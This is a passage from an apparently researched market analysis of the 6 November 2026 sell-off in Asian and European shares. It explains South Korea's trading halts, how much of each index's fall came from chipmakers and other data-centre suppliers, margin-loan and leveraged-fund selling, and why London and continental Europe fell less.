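The other brake, the "sidecar", affects only program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. Many of these programs compare share prices with index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later at a fixed price. If futures become cheaper than the shares, a program buys the futures and sells the shares, so a fall in one market quickly spreads to the other. When Kospi futures fall 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program sell orders for five minutes. For the Kosdaq, a market for smaller companies, futures must fall 6% and the index 3%.

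The exchange used the sidecar on both markets on 6 November, as it had on Thursday, at about 9:06 on the Kosdaq and 9:34 on the Kospi. A halt that starts at 9:03 lasts until 9:23, and the auction that follows lasts until 9:33. The Kospi sidecar therefore came about a minute after normal trading resumed, which is as early as the one-minute condition allows. Futures must have been already at least 5% down when trading restarted, so the half-hour pause had not brought prices back close to Thursday's level.

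### Do halts calm selling?

Economists have argued about trading halts since the crash of 1987. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made the case for them in 1991. They argued that many potential buyers stay away during a crash because they do not know what price their orders will get. A pause lets these buyers see how many shares are for sale and come back.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made the opposing case in 1994. If investors expect a halt at 8%, those who want to sell will hurry to sell at 6% or 7%, for fear of getting stuck. Their selling pushes the index towards the threshold, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a more recent paper by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar result. In its model, prices near the threshold fall lower and swing more than they would without the rule, and a halt becomes more likely.

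The best-known example is the rule China introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes at a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. Prices reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. South Korea's are seven percentage points apart, which makes such a rush less likely.

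The magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt, probably explains little of the fall on 6 November, because Samsung and SK Hynix were down more in premarket trading than when the halt began. After the halt, the index stayed above its early low. This is consistent with the pause having helped, but buyers might have appeared by 9:30 anyway.

Earlier halts in 2026 had mixed results. On 29 July the Kospi fell by as much as 12.63% despite a halt, then closed 5.98% down. On 15 October the exchange halted the Kosdaq at 12:23 and the Kospi 15 minutes later, according to NewsTomato's *양대 증시 서킷브레이커에 금융위 긴급회의…이억원 직접 주재* (2026). Investors who could no longer sell on one market may have sold on the other, but the same bad news could have brought down both. Halts had become almost routine by November. That Friday's halt was the Kospi's eleventh of the year according to 윤 (2026)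 in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, but the tenth according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

### How much of the fall came from two companies

SK Hynix closed 10.44% lower and Samsung 6.35%. SK Hynix's larger fall is consistent with fears about data centres, because it sells little besides memory chips, while Samsung also makes phones and household appliances.

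The Kospi weights companies by market value. According to Park (2026), in *Black Friday*, the two chipmakers made up around 46% of the index on Friday. Because they fell further than the other shares, their weight at Thursday's close must have been slightly higher, about 47%. If the two companies were worth the same, their average fall was 8.4%, and the calculation is:

- Samsung and SK Hynix: 0.47 × -8.4% = -3.9 percentage points
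- All other companies: -6.0 - (-3.9) = -2.1 percentage points
- Average fall of the other companies: -2.1 / 0.53 = about -4%

Samsung and SK Hynix therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the day's fall. Samsung is worth more than SK Hynix, which lowers the estimate slightly. However the 47% is split between them, their combined contribution is between 3.0 and 4.9 points.

The other companies' average fall of 4% was also large, close to the S&P 500's 4.4% fall the day before. Some of them also depend on the AI buildout, as shown by the closing prices in *'검은 금요일' 5000선 간신히 지킨 코스피⋯외국인 2.8조 '팔자'* (윤, 2026).

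| Company | Main business | Change on 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Investment Holdings | Stockbroking and investment | -17.34% |
| Hyosung Heavy Industries | Power equipment | -11.95% |
| SK Square | Holding company with a large stake in SK Hynix | -10.51% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | -10.44% |
| Mirae Asset Securities | Stockbroking | -7.90% |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Electronic components | -7.84% |
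| LG Innotek | Electronic components | -7.02% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips, phones and appliances | -6.35% |
| KB Financial | Banking | -3.82% |
| Woori Financial | Banking | -1.72% |

Hyosung Heavy, whose transformers carry power to large electricity users, fell further than either chipmaker. Banks, which sell nothing to data centres, lost much less. These falls are consistent with investors mainly marking down suppliers of the data-centre buildout.

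Other falls are harder to explain by AI. Hyundai Motor was down 8% that morning, about as much as Samsung, though cars have little to do with data centres. Brokers' shares can fall in any crash, because brokers earn commissions from trading and lend money to people who buy shares. But Korea Investment Holdings dropped 17%, far more than its rivals, which suggests that it also had problems specific to the company.

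### Who sold

Foreign investors sold a net 2.77 trillion won (about $2 billion) of Kospi shares on Friday. South Korean institutions, such as pension funds and asset managers, bought a net 1.70 trillion won and individuals 0.60 trillion. Other buyers took the rest. On the Kosdaq, individuals and foreigners each sold a net total of roughly 0.1 trillion won, while institutions were net buyers.

Foreigners did most of their selling after the Kospi's early plunge, while the index was recovering some of its losses, which complicates 윤's view that their selling caused the fall. By 9:48 the index was down 7.8%, but foreigners had sold only 0.25 trillion won net, less than a tenth of their total for the day. The early plunge seems to have come more from buyers lowering their bids after the news from New York than from heavy foreign selling, though these figures exclude futures, which foreigners may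 have sold earlier.

Friday's net foreign sales were also small relative to the market, at less than 0.1% of its remaining value. 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락* (2026) reported that Kospi companies had lost 3,275 trillion won, or 44% of their combined value, since the peak, which leaves about 4,170 trillion won.

The exchange rate does not suggest that investors were rushing to move money out of South Korea either. The won closed at 1,356.6 to the dollar on Friday, about 6% stronger than on 29 July, when the Kospi was also crashing. It strengthened again on Monday even though foreigners were still selling shares.

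### Why South Korea was so exposed

Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Their combined share of the Kospi, South Korea's main stock index, rose from 42.2% in May to a peak of 57.11% in June. At that peak, investors who bought a Kospi index fund to spread their risk were putting more than half their money into two companies in the same business.

Share prices also had a long way to fall. The Kospi more than doubled between the end of December and mid-June, according to Gulf News' *Global stock rout* (2026), and stood at 9,114.55 on 22 June. The next day it fell 9.99% to 8,203.84, as Jun (2026) reported in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*. Individuals bought about 8 trillion won of shares during that crash, while foreigners and institutions sold, according to 김 (2026) in *코스피, 외인·기관 8.6조 '폭풍 매도'에 9.9%대 급락···8203.84 마감*.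 Anyone who bought the index at that day's close had lost 38% by 6 November, which probably helps explain why individuals bought less than a tenth as much this time.

Many individuals had also borrowed to invest. A South Korean broker that lends money for share purchases must hold collateral worth at least 140% of the loan, and brokers usually require clients to stay near that level. An investor who borrows 10 million won and adds 6 million of their own to buy SK Hynix shares starts with collateral worth 160% of the loan. SK Hynix lost roughly 19% over the two days, which would cut the holding to about 12.9 million won, or 129% of the loan. The investor would then have to add 1.1 million won of collateral to return to 140%. If they could not, the broker would have to sell about 2.8 million won of shares, more than a fifth of the holding, to pay down the loan.

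Leveraged exchange-traded funds add to the selling in a different way. These funds trade like shares, and many aim to double a share's daily return. Such a fund holds 200 won of exposure to the share for every 100 won of investors' money. When SK Hynix falls 10.44%, the fund loses 20.9 won and has 79.1 won left. Its exposure is now 179.1 won, but it should be only 158.2 won, twice what is left, so the fund must sell 20.9 won's worth, usually near the end of the day.

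Xinhua reported that funds of this kind tied to Samsung and SK Hynix had worsened July's crash. They probably mattered less on 6 November, since the index rose between midday and the close, when their selling should have been heaviest. Individuals also bought more Kospi shares than they sold, so forced sales by borrowers were smaller than other individuals' purchases.

Some South Korean analysts thought the market had overreacted. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities said demand for server memory was still firm and the US restrictions would mostly affect new projects from 2028 onwards. Lee Kyung-min of Daishin Securities calculated that at 5,330 points, the Kospi's companies would be valued at just their expected net assets. The index closed 5% below that level on Friday. That is a low price for profitable companies, but it offers investors less protection when chip factories make up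 much of those assets, because the factories lose value if demand for chips drops.

### The government's response

On Friday, Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il met the heads of the two financial regulators and a deputy governor of the central bank. They suspended the collateral rule for margin loans for three months from Monday 9 November. This let brokers postpone forced sales or accept less collateral, depending on the borrower (윤, *증시 폭락 '반대매매' 완화, 신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제*, 2026). The ruling party's leaders met officials that evening and agreed to watch markets over the weekend (이데일리, *당정, 코스피 이틀 새 11% 급락에 국회서 '긴급 간담회' 개최*, 2026).

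The suspension was meant to stop forced sales from pushing prices lower and triggering more forced sales. 양 (2026), in *정부, 시장안정책 다시 시험대…반대매매 부담만 줄여*, judged that it eased only the pressure of forced sales. It could not stop foreigners, who sold far more than anyone else that day, or ease doubts about US demand for chips. It also moved some of the risk to brokers. In the SK Hynix example, the loan exceeds the value of the shares once they have fallen 37.5% from the purchase price, and a broker that waits that long may not recover the full loan.

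## Japan, Taiwan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region

Japan's two main share indices each fell almost 6% on Friday 6 November, and Taiwan's Taiex fell 4.5%. However, the Taiex lost 12.2% over the week, somewhat more than South Korea's Kospi and nearly twice as much as Japan's broad Topix index.

| Index | 2 Nov | 3 and 4 Nov | 5 Nov | 6 Nov | Close on 6 Nov | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
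| Nikkei 225 | -0.3% | -1.42% | -1.79% | -5.96% | 57,434.77 | -9.3% |
| Topix | -0.9% | -0.9% | +1.16% | -5.90% | 3,707.99 | -6.5% |
| Taiex | -0.65% | -4.4% | -3.20% | -4.51% | 39,701.64 | -12.2% |

Share prices elsewhere in the region fell much less on Friday. The Shanghai Composite closed 1.10% lower. At midday in Tokyo, Hong Kong's Hang Seng was down 0.7% and Australia's ASX 200 was down 1.0%.

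The Nikkei fell 3,643 points on Friday, its third-largest point loss on record, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei posts 3rd-largest point drop on record as AI-linked stocks tumble* (2026). That left the index 21% below its record of 22 June. Unlike Seoul, Tokyo did not halt trading. Japan's circuit breakers apply to futures and start at an 8% move for Nikkei futures; the index was down just over 7% at its worst.

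The selling had begun on Wednesday, when Tokyo reopened after a public holiday while US votes were still being counted. The Nikkei fell by as much as 4%, and SoftBank, a technology investor with large stakes in AI companies, fell by nearly 10% (每日经济新闻's *日经225指数日内重挫4%，软银集团跌近10%* (2026)). Bargain hunters then bought shares, and the index closed only 1.42% lower (News On Japan's *Tokyo Shares Tumble Wednesday Despite Strong Corporate Earnings*).

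### How the Nikkei is calculated

On Thursday the Nikkei fell 1.79% while the Topix rose 1.16%. Both cover large Japanese companies, but the Topix weights them by market value and the Nikkei by share price:

Nikkei 225 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₂₅) / D

Here p is a company's share price, adjusted mainly for past share splits, and D is a divisor that keeps the index from jumping when its membership changes. The number of shares a company has issued does not affect the calculation.

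Suppose an index has two members. A chip-equipment maker has 100 million shares at ¥20,000 each, so it is worth ¥2 trillion. A carmaker has 5 billion shares at ¥2,000 each, so it is worth ¥10 trillion. If the equipment maker falls 10% and the carmaker rises 3%, their combined value rises 0.8%, from ¥12 trillion to ¥12.1 trillion. But the sum of their share prices drops from ¥22,000 to ¥20,060, so a price-weighted index loses 8.8%.

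Investors in Tokyo also sold AI shares on Thursday. Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, fell 15%, the chip-inspection company Lasertec 14% and the memory maker Kioxia 13%, according to 金融界's *全球AI股抛售潮蔓延，日本日经225指数暴跌超6%，较历史高点回撤逾20%* (2026). Investors moved the money into other Japanese shares, relieved that the US election was over (Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks mixed as investors shift from tech shares to other sectors*, 2026). Buying shares with little exposure to AI when AI shares fall is known as the anti-AI trade. The Nikkei lost 1,111 points that day, but would have gained about 720 if it had risen by the same percentage as the Topix.

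The same split had appeared the previous Friday, 30 October, when the Nikkei fell 2.12% and the Topix 0.95%. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end lower as tech earnings weigh* (2026) attributed that fall to the heavyweights Advantest, SoftBank and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron.

On 6 November price weighting made almost no difference to the Nikkei's fall. If the index had fallen by the same percentage as the Topix, it would have lost about 3,602 points, only 41 fewer than it did. Technology shares were again among the biggest losers. SoftBank closed 10.6% lower and Kioxia 10.0% lower, Advantest was down about 9% during the morning, and Tokyo Electron fell 13% in early trading (每日经济新闻's *日经225指数跌幅扩大至超6%，东京电子跌13%*, 2026).

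SoftBank's fall took about 65 points off the Nikkei for every 1% of the index it made up. If SoftBank, Advantest and Tokyo Electron together made up a fifth of the index, roughly in line with recent years, an average fall of 10% in the three would have taken about 1,220 points off it, a third of the day's loss. The other 222 companies would then have fallen by 5% on average, so the Nikkei would have fallen sharply even without its most expensive technology shares.

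### Why almost everything fell in Tokyo on Friday

All 33 industries in the Topix fell on Friday, according to exchange data in 日本時事新聞's *東京市場が急落、TOPIXは5.90％安の3707.99 33業種すべて下落、食料品は10％安* (2026). Steelmakers fell least, by 2.71%. Value shares, which are cheap relative to the companies' profits or assets, fell 6.02%, slightly more than growth shares at 5.77%. If investors had been marking down only suppliers to data centres, steelmakers and property companies should have done much better.

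Part of the answer is that many of these shares had jumped the day before.

| Industry | 5 November | 6 November | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-ferrous metals, including cable makers | -7.50% | -7.19% | -14.2% |
| Food, including tobacco | +4.16% | -10.02% | -6.3% |
| Property | +7.17% | -7.27% | -0.6% |
| Air transport | +6.36% | -3.45% | +2.7% |
| Transport equipment, including cars | +11.81% | -5.38% | +5.8% |

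Over the two days, shares in the cable makers' industry fell 14%, property companies ended about where they started and carmakers gained. Growth shares lost 6.4%, about twice as much as value shares. The idea that exposure to the AI buildout determined the losses fits the two-day figures much better than it fits Friday's.

Investors sold on Friday what they had bought on Thursday. Analysts quoted by Xinhua pointed to a new worry about a possible economic slowdown, which would hurt carmakers and property companies as well as chipmakers. 金融界 also mentioned profit-taking and institutions cutting their borrowing. Forced selling could explain the reversal, because an investor who needs cash may well sell a share that has just risen 10%.

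Currency losses are a poor explanation for the sell-off. The yen strengthened early on Friday, but by midday a dollar cost ¥157.97, slightly more than the day before, according to Kageyama. The 8.38% fall in oil and coal shares is the hardest to explain, because crude oil was rising. Investors might have feared a slowdown, or they might have been selling indiscriminately.

### Companies with news of their own

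Toyota's shares also fell sharply on Friday, more likely because investors were locking in gains in a falling market than because Toyota had disappointed them. The shares had jumped 16.68% on Thursday, their biggest daily gain since 1987, according to 东方财富网's *丰田汽车，创1987年以来最大单日涨幅* (2026). Kageyama linked Friday's drop to "lackluster profits" reported the day before, but operating profit for July to September rose 34% to ¥1.127 trillion, well above the ¥992 billion that analysts expected, and Toyota raised its forecast for the year from ¥3.4 trillion to ¥3.9 trillion (金融界's *美股异动丨丰田盘前涨超8%，Q3营业利润1.127万亿日元超预期，全年指引上调、回购加码*, 2026).

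Nintendo also reported results on Thursday, and *Weiterhin sinkende Konsolen-Verkaufszahlen lassen die Anleger von Nintendo in Deckung gehen* (2026) attributed investors' retreat from the stock to falling console sales. Sony's shares fell only slightly after it reported booming results, helped by a Spider-Man film.

Japan Tobacco's fall had the clearest cause separate from the AI sell-off. On Thursday Russia seized control of the company's Russian operations (Euronews' *Putin seizes Russian operations of Japanese tobacco giant JTI*, 2026). Russia was expected to provide about a quarter of the company's operating profit in 2026. The shares fell 19.3% on Friday, their largest daily drop ever, according to Lenta.ru's *Акции лишившейся права управлять российскими активами компании рухнули* (2026). They fell another 15.95% on Monday, while the Nikkei rose (EconoTimes' *Japan Tobacco Shares Close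 Limit Down After Russian Orders Cover Seven Units*, 2026).

The Tokyo exchange counts Japan Tobacco as a food company, which helps explain why food was Friday's worst industry. If all other food companies fell 5.9%, like the market as a whole, Japan Tobacco would need to make up about 31% of the food index to produce the 10% drop, which is plausible for a company of its size. Much of the fall in food shares came from events in Moscow, but an investor who saw only that they had fallen more than chip shares might have concluded that panic had spread through the market.

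### Taiwan

Taiwan's market does not let any share fall more than 10% in a day, so the Taiex cannot fall more than that either. This limit made Friday's trading look calmer than it was. Just after the opening, the Taiex was down 8.99%, close to the limit and its largest fall ever during a session. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips under contract, was down 9.82%. Both then recovered about half of their losses, and TSMC closed 4.69% lower, as 김 (2026) reports in *"떨어지는 반도체주엔 날개가 없다"…TSMC·창신메모리도 '곡소리'*.

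TSMC's weight in the index, more than 40% in May, means that it accounted for a large part of the fall:

- TSMC: 0.40 × -4.69% = -1.9 percentage points
- All other companies: -4.51 - (-1.9) = -2.6 percentage points
- Average fall of the other companies: -2.6 / 0.60 = about -4.4%

Taiwan's other companies fell almost as far as TSMC, whereas in Seoul the two big chipmakers fell about twice as far as the rest of the market. Many of Taiwan's other large companies also supply data centres, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), which assembles AI servers, and Delta Electronics, which makes power and cooling equipment. Their shares do not always move together. On 20 November, when the Taiex fell 6.23%, Hon Hai lost 4.76% and Delta fell by the 10% daily limit (Xinhua's *Taiwan stocks record third-largest single-day decline*, 2026).

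The Taiex fell less than the Kospi on Friday partly because it had already fallen so far. It had now lost ground for seven sessions in a row and had its worst week since 2001. Turnover rose 35% from Thursday to NT$1.25 trillion ($37.7 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Shares Fall 4.51% as Turnover Reaches NT$1.25 Trillion* (2026) and its report on Thursday's session, *Taiwan Shares Lose 1,374 Points to Close at 41,574.72* (2026).

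Foreign investors had been selling Taiwanese shares since before the US election. 김 cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $45 billion in net foreign sales since the start of October. Foreigners withdrew roughly $2 billion from Kospi shares on Friday, a small amount by comparison. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, asked the public not to panic and promised measures to help the market recover.

### Why China, Hong Kong and Australia fell less

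The most obvious explanation for China's smaller losses is that its large companies sell relatively little to US data centres. Trading earlier in the week supports this explanation. On Wednesday morning, while the Nikkei was falling 4%, the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, rose 0.85%. On Thursday the Hang Seng gained 877 points, or about 3.7%, led by the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and NetEase. 每日经济新闻 reported that Chinese companies listed in New York also rose on Thursday, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%.

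Tencent and Alibaba run their own data centres, so they buy chips and servers rather than sell them to American developers. They do not lose orders when the US buildout slows, and they might even pay less for memory chips. The Hang Seng fell 0.7% on Friday morning but, after Thursday's jump, was still well above Wednesday's close.

China's chipmakers fell more than its wider market. The STAR 50 fell 2.60% on Friday, more than twice as much as the Shanghai Composite. CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, fell 4.98%, less than half as much as SK Hynix. CXMT sells mostly to Chinese customers, but memory prices depend on demand everywhere, which may be why its shares still fell. The Shanghai Composite also leaves out some of China's most exposed companies because they trade in Shenzhen. One is Zhongji Innolight, whose optical parts connect servers in US data centres.

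Another explanation is that domestic investors own most shares in mainland China and do not have to sell when a fund in New York loses money. This does not explain Hong Kong, where mainland investors sold a net HK$21.3 billion of shares on Thursday while prices soared. In Seoul, domestic investors bought almost everything that foreigners sold, but the market still fell 6%. Domestic buyers may have mattered more in Shanghai because the government was encouraging them. On 3 November the central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, had promised to keep the stock, bond and currency markets stable.

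Australia's ASX 200 consists largely of banks and mining companies, with technology making up only a few per cent. If technology shares made up 3% of the index and fell 10%, they would lower it by 0.3 percentage points, and the other companies would have to fall 0.7% on average to produce the 1.0% loss at midday.

This arithmetic explains why Australia had no chip crash, but not why its banks and miners held up so well. In Tokyo, even steelmakers fell 2.71%, and in Seoul two large banking groups fell between 1.7% and 3.8%. An index of only such companies would have fallen further than the ASX 200 had by midday, so Australian banks and miners avoided some of the selling that hit similar companies in Japan and South Korea. One possible reason is that foreign funds had made large profits in Tokyo and Seoul during the AI boom and so had more to sell there.

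### What Asian suppliers stood to lose

Investors saw chipmakers and data-centre suppliers in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan as especially vulnerable to a US slowdown, according to Reuters. Michael McCarthy of the online broker Moomoo told Reuters that "there's been a real shift in sentiment" and thought the market was now heading down. In Tokyo, one broker told clients to wait for the storm to pass, while another warned that some chip shares could fall by their daily limits (News On Japan's *Nikkei Plunges Over 4,300 Points Friday Morning*).

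Few of these comments gave a figure for the orders at risk. News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls 429 Points as Nvidia Turmoil Rattles Tokyo Stocks* reported that Ibiden, a Japanese company that makes the base layers on which AI chips sit, had Nvidia-related sales of more than ¥120 billion in its last financial year, about 30% of its revenue. If Nvidia postponed 8% of a year's orders, in line with Morgan Stanley's later estimate of construction delays, Ibiden would receive about 2.4% of a year's revenue late. Only a far deeper or longer slowdown would seriously damage the company.

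Taiwan's development minister, Yeh Chun-hsien, expected the worries to affect local shares only briefly. He said on 2 November that the island's hardware makers had orders through 2027 and enough financing, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's Taiex Falls 0.65% as Minister Sees Brief AI Market Impact* (2026). He spoke the day before Americans voted, so he was addressing doubts about the returns on AI spending, not the threat of construction bans. His point still fits what analysts later said about those bans, that most sites due in 2027 were already under construction and the risk lay in 2028.

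But orders through 2027 protect only a small part of a company's share price. If a share costs 20 times the company's yearly profit per share, the profit from the 14 months to the end of 2027 covers about 6% of the price, and the rest depends on later orders. At the same ratio, TSMC's 4.69% fall on Friday equalled almost a full year's profit. A few months' delay at some American sites would cost TSMC much less than that, so either investors expected the slowdown to last well beyond 2028 or they sold too cheaply.

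## London and continental Europe

European share prices fell much less than those in Tokyo and Seoul on Friday 6 November. London's FTSE 100 closed 1.01% lower, France's CAC 40 0.81% and Germany's DAX 1.92%. The Euro Stoxx 50, which covers 50 large companies in the euro area, lost 0.98%. Shares in several of Europe's best-known suppliers to the AI buildout rose.

### How sharp was London's fall?

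The FTSE 100's high on Friday was less than two points above Thursday's close, according to EconoTimes' *FTSE 100 Falls 1.01% as Reports Cite AI Spending Worries* (2026). The index probably reached that high at the opening, before most of its shares had traded. Norman and Armstrong's *FTSE 100 Live* (2026) reported that it was down 1.6% soon afterwards.

| Time in London | FTSE 100 | Change from Thursday's close |
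|---|---|---|
| Thursday's close | 10,782.66 | |
| Friday, early trading | About 10,605 | -1.6% |
| 11:43 | 10,540.78 | -2.2% |
| Day's low | 10,528.07 | -2.4% |
| 16:30, close | 10,673.94 | -1.0% |

The FTSE 100's fall on Friday was sharp in the morning, when the index reached a four-week low (*FTSE 100 Down 2.3% On Widespread Selling*, 2026), but not over the whole day, because the index had recovered 57% of its loss by the close. It had lost more on Tuesday 3 November, falling 1.14% before any US results were known (trend.at, *Europas Börsen schließen mit Verlusten am Dienstag*, 2026). Even after Friday's fall, it stood slightly above Tuesday's close.

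*Aktien Europa Schluss* (2026) linked the smaller losses at the close to the US recovery, which came too late for Asia. The midday figures in trend.at's *Europas Börsen bauen Verluste weiter aus* (2026) are therefore fairer to compare with Tokyo and Seoul.

| Index | Midday, 6 November | Close, 6 November | Friday's close compared with Tuesday's |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 | -2.20% | -1.01% | +0.3% |
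| DAX | -2.29% | -1.92% | -0.2% |
| Euro Stoxx 50 | -1.48% | -0.98% | +0.4% |

By midday, London had fallen about a third as much as Tokyo and Seoul had by their closes. It later recovered 1.2 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the final gap between London and Seoul. The timing of the US rebound therefore explains some of Europe's smaller fall, but most of the gap existed before New York opened.

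Europe's losses were much smaller than Asia's even counting Thursday, when European markets had already begun to react to the fall in New York. The main European indices went from gains to losses that day as the mood in the US changed (wallstreetONLINE's *Ins Minus gedreht*, 2026), but the Euro Stoxx 50 ended only 0.55% down. Its loss over Thursday and Friday was about 1.5%, against 11% for South Korea's Kospi and nearly 8% for Japan's Nikkei 225.

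### London's biggest losers had little to do with AI

The five FTSE 100 companies that fell most were a mixed group. *伦敦股市6日下跌* (张, 2026) lists them and the five that rose most.

| Company | Main business | Change on 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Telephone and broadband services | -6.38% |
| Airtel Africa | Mobile phone services in Africa | -4.01% |
| Hiscox | Insurance | -3.38% |
| Sage | Accounting software | -3.20% |
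| British American Tobacco | Cigarettes | -3.18% |
| International Airlines Group | Airlines, including British Airways | +1.52% |
| Rolls-Royce | Aircraft engines and power systems | +1.74% |
| Endeavour Mining | Gold mining | +2.02% |
| Scottish Mortgage | Investment trust that favours technology | +2.51% |
| Coca-Cola HBC | Bottling | +3.36% |

None of the five biggest losers is an important supplier to data centres. Sage is the only technology company among them, and its fall is hard to explain by slower AI growth. London's software shares had jumped in September when large AI companies called for slower development (Koopman, 2026, *London software stocks enjoy 'boon' after calls for AI slowdown*). Investors had worried that AI would take business from software companies, so a slowdown was a relief. By that logic, Sage should have risen on 6 November. Its fall is more consistent with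 investors selling shares in general, or technology shares, than with a careful estimate of how fewer data centres would affect it.

British American Tobacco may have suffered from Russia's seizure of Japan Tobacco's operations the day before, although it had sold its own Russian business in 2023. BT fell much more than the other companies, which suggests a separate cause. Its fall made little difference to the index, taking off less than 0.07 percentage points if BT made up 1% of the FTSE 100. Since no other company lost much more than 4%, London's decline must have come from modest falls in many shares.

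Two of the companies that rose have links to AI. Rolls-Royce sells backup generators to data centres, though its aircraft engine business is much larger. Scottish Mortgage is an investment trust, a listed company that owns shares in other companies, and SpaceX has long been one of its largest holdings. Reuters reported that SpaceX was up 7% in New York around the time London closed. A British investor who owned the trust for its technology holdings therefore gained that day, while the owner of an ordinary FTSE 100 fund lost money.

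### Why did ASML and Siemens Energy rise?

On the continent, companies that supply the AI buildout did better than the market. trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 fällt um 1 %* (2026) lists closing gains of 2.7% for ASML, 2.4% for ASM International and 3.7% for Siemens Energy. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASM International makes equipment that deposits very thin layers of material on chips. Siemens Energy makes gas turbines and electrical grid equipment, much like GE Vernova in the US. Infineon, a German company whose chips control electric power, was up 2.1% at midday.

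These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that the sell-off spread between countries through shared customers. If it had, ASML should have fallen with the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, which was down 13% in early trading. The US rebound can't explain the difference, because ASML was already up 3.5% at midday in Europe, before New York opened.

Shares in the European companies had fallen earlier in the week. On Thursday The Irish Times' *Europe's STOXX 600 hovers near all-time high* (2026) reported that technology shares were lagging while the Stoxx Europe 600, an index of 600 companies across the continent, was close to its record. Technology shares then tumbled before the close, according to dpa-AFX's *European Markets Pare Early Gains, Close On Weak Note; Tech Stocks Tumble* (2026). The headline of *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Leichter* (2026), a Dow Jones report from the same day, refers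 to a continuing move out of chip shares. On Friday trend.at described the gains in AI shares as a recovery from these falls.

That explains only part of the difference, since Japanese chip shares had also plunged on Thursday and fell again on Friday. The mood seems to have improved between the Asian and European mornings. TSMC, one of ASML's most important customers, recovered about half of its early loss before Taipei closed, two and a half hours before trading began in Europe, so investors in Amsterdam could see that the worst of the panic over chips had eased.

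News from Lam Research, a US competitor in chipmaking equipment, may have helped later in the day. Its shares gained 8.2% after it announced a share buyback of up to $25 billion, according to AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026).

For the week as a whole, the pattern in Europe looks more familiar. Euronews' *Trump's midterm defeat* (2026) called it one of the year's sharpest rotations (shifts of money from one group of shares to another), with banks rallying and chip shares sinking on fears about data centres. Financial shares fell on Thursday, so the banks probably made most of their gains on Wednesday, when the Euro Stoxx 50 rose about 2%. Investors in European shares therefore also moved away from AI, but that move had partly reversed by Friday.

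### Germany's larger fall

The DAX fell about twice as far as the other main European indices, even though Siemens Energy and Infineon are both members. It had further to fall because it had reached a record 26,692 points during Thursday's trading. At one point on Friday it was more than 1,000 points below that.

Insurance was the worst-performing industry in Europe. Munich Re and Hannover Re, which insure other insurers, each lost more than 4%, and Hiscox was among London's biggest losers. News about insurance itself seems a likelier cause than the wider market fall. Insurers own large portfolios of bonds and shares, so they lose money when markets fall, but that would not normally make their own shares fall several times as far as the market.

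Two other large falls in German shares also had little to do with AI. The arms manufacturer Rheinmetall fell 3.4% as analysts cut their price targets after a profit warning. Daimler Truck also fell 3.4% after reporting weak orders in its quarterly results.

These four companies cannot account for most of the DAX's 1.92% loss. If they made up a tenth of the index, a 4% fall in each would have lowered it by 0.4%. Most of the rest must have come from selling across the market, probably including profit-taking after the record high.

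Jochen Stanzl, a market analyst at Consorsbank, blamed fear that the Democrats would stop the expansion of AI. He said investors had worried for months that a few technology companies would drag down the big US indices. Those fears explain why a German investor might have sold shares in general on Friday, but not why the shares most clearly linked to AI rose.

### Why Europe fell less than Tokyo and Seoul

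European indices contain fewer companies tied to AI, according to an AP report carried by AsiaOne. The clearest case is London's FTSE 100, whose largest companies include HSBC (banking), AstraZeneca (drugs), Shell (oil) and Rio Tinto (mining). Technology companies make up only a per cent or two of the index, so a 10% fall in all of them would lower it by 0.2% at most.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters in comparison with Seoul. On 6 November Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up about 47% of the Kospi and lost an average of about 8.4%. Suppose the FTSE 100 had held the same two companies at the same weight, and its other shares had fallen 1%:

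- The two chipmakers: 0.47 × -8.4% = -3.9 percentage points
- All other companies: 0.53 × -1% = -0.5 percentage points
- FTSE 100: about -4.5%

The index would have lost 4.5% instead of 1%. The two chipmakers therefore account for about 3.5 percentage points of the five-point gap between London and Seoul. The remaining 1.5 points came from other shares, which fell about 4% on average in Seoul.

Those ordinary shares include South Korean suppliers of data-centre equipment, and London has few companies like them. Borrowing by individual investors may also have made the South Korean market more fragile. The exact split depends on the assumptions, but London's loss was clearly smaller because its index has few AI companies.

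This explanation does not work for the Euro Stoxx 50 on Friday, because ASML, one of the index's largest members, rose 2.7%. If ASML made up a tenth of the index, its gain added about 0.27 percentage points, and the other 49 companies fell 1.4% on average. With fewer AI suppliers, the index would have fallen slightly more.

Europe is harder to compare with Tokyo, where nearly everything fell on Friday, including many shares that had jumped the day before. European shares had made a smaller jump on Wednesday and gave up some of it on each of the next two days. Friday's figures therefore exaggerate the difference between the two markets. European shares still did better over the week, with the Euro Stoxx 50 rising 0.6% while Japan's broad Topix index fell 6.5%.

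The losses in Europe were also short-lived. By Friday 13 November the FTSE 100 and the DAX had more than made up the fall and were 2.1% and 3.6% above their closes of 6 November, according to trend.at's *Europas Börsen schließen ohne klare Richtung* (2026).

### Oil, interest rates and jobs

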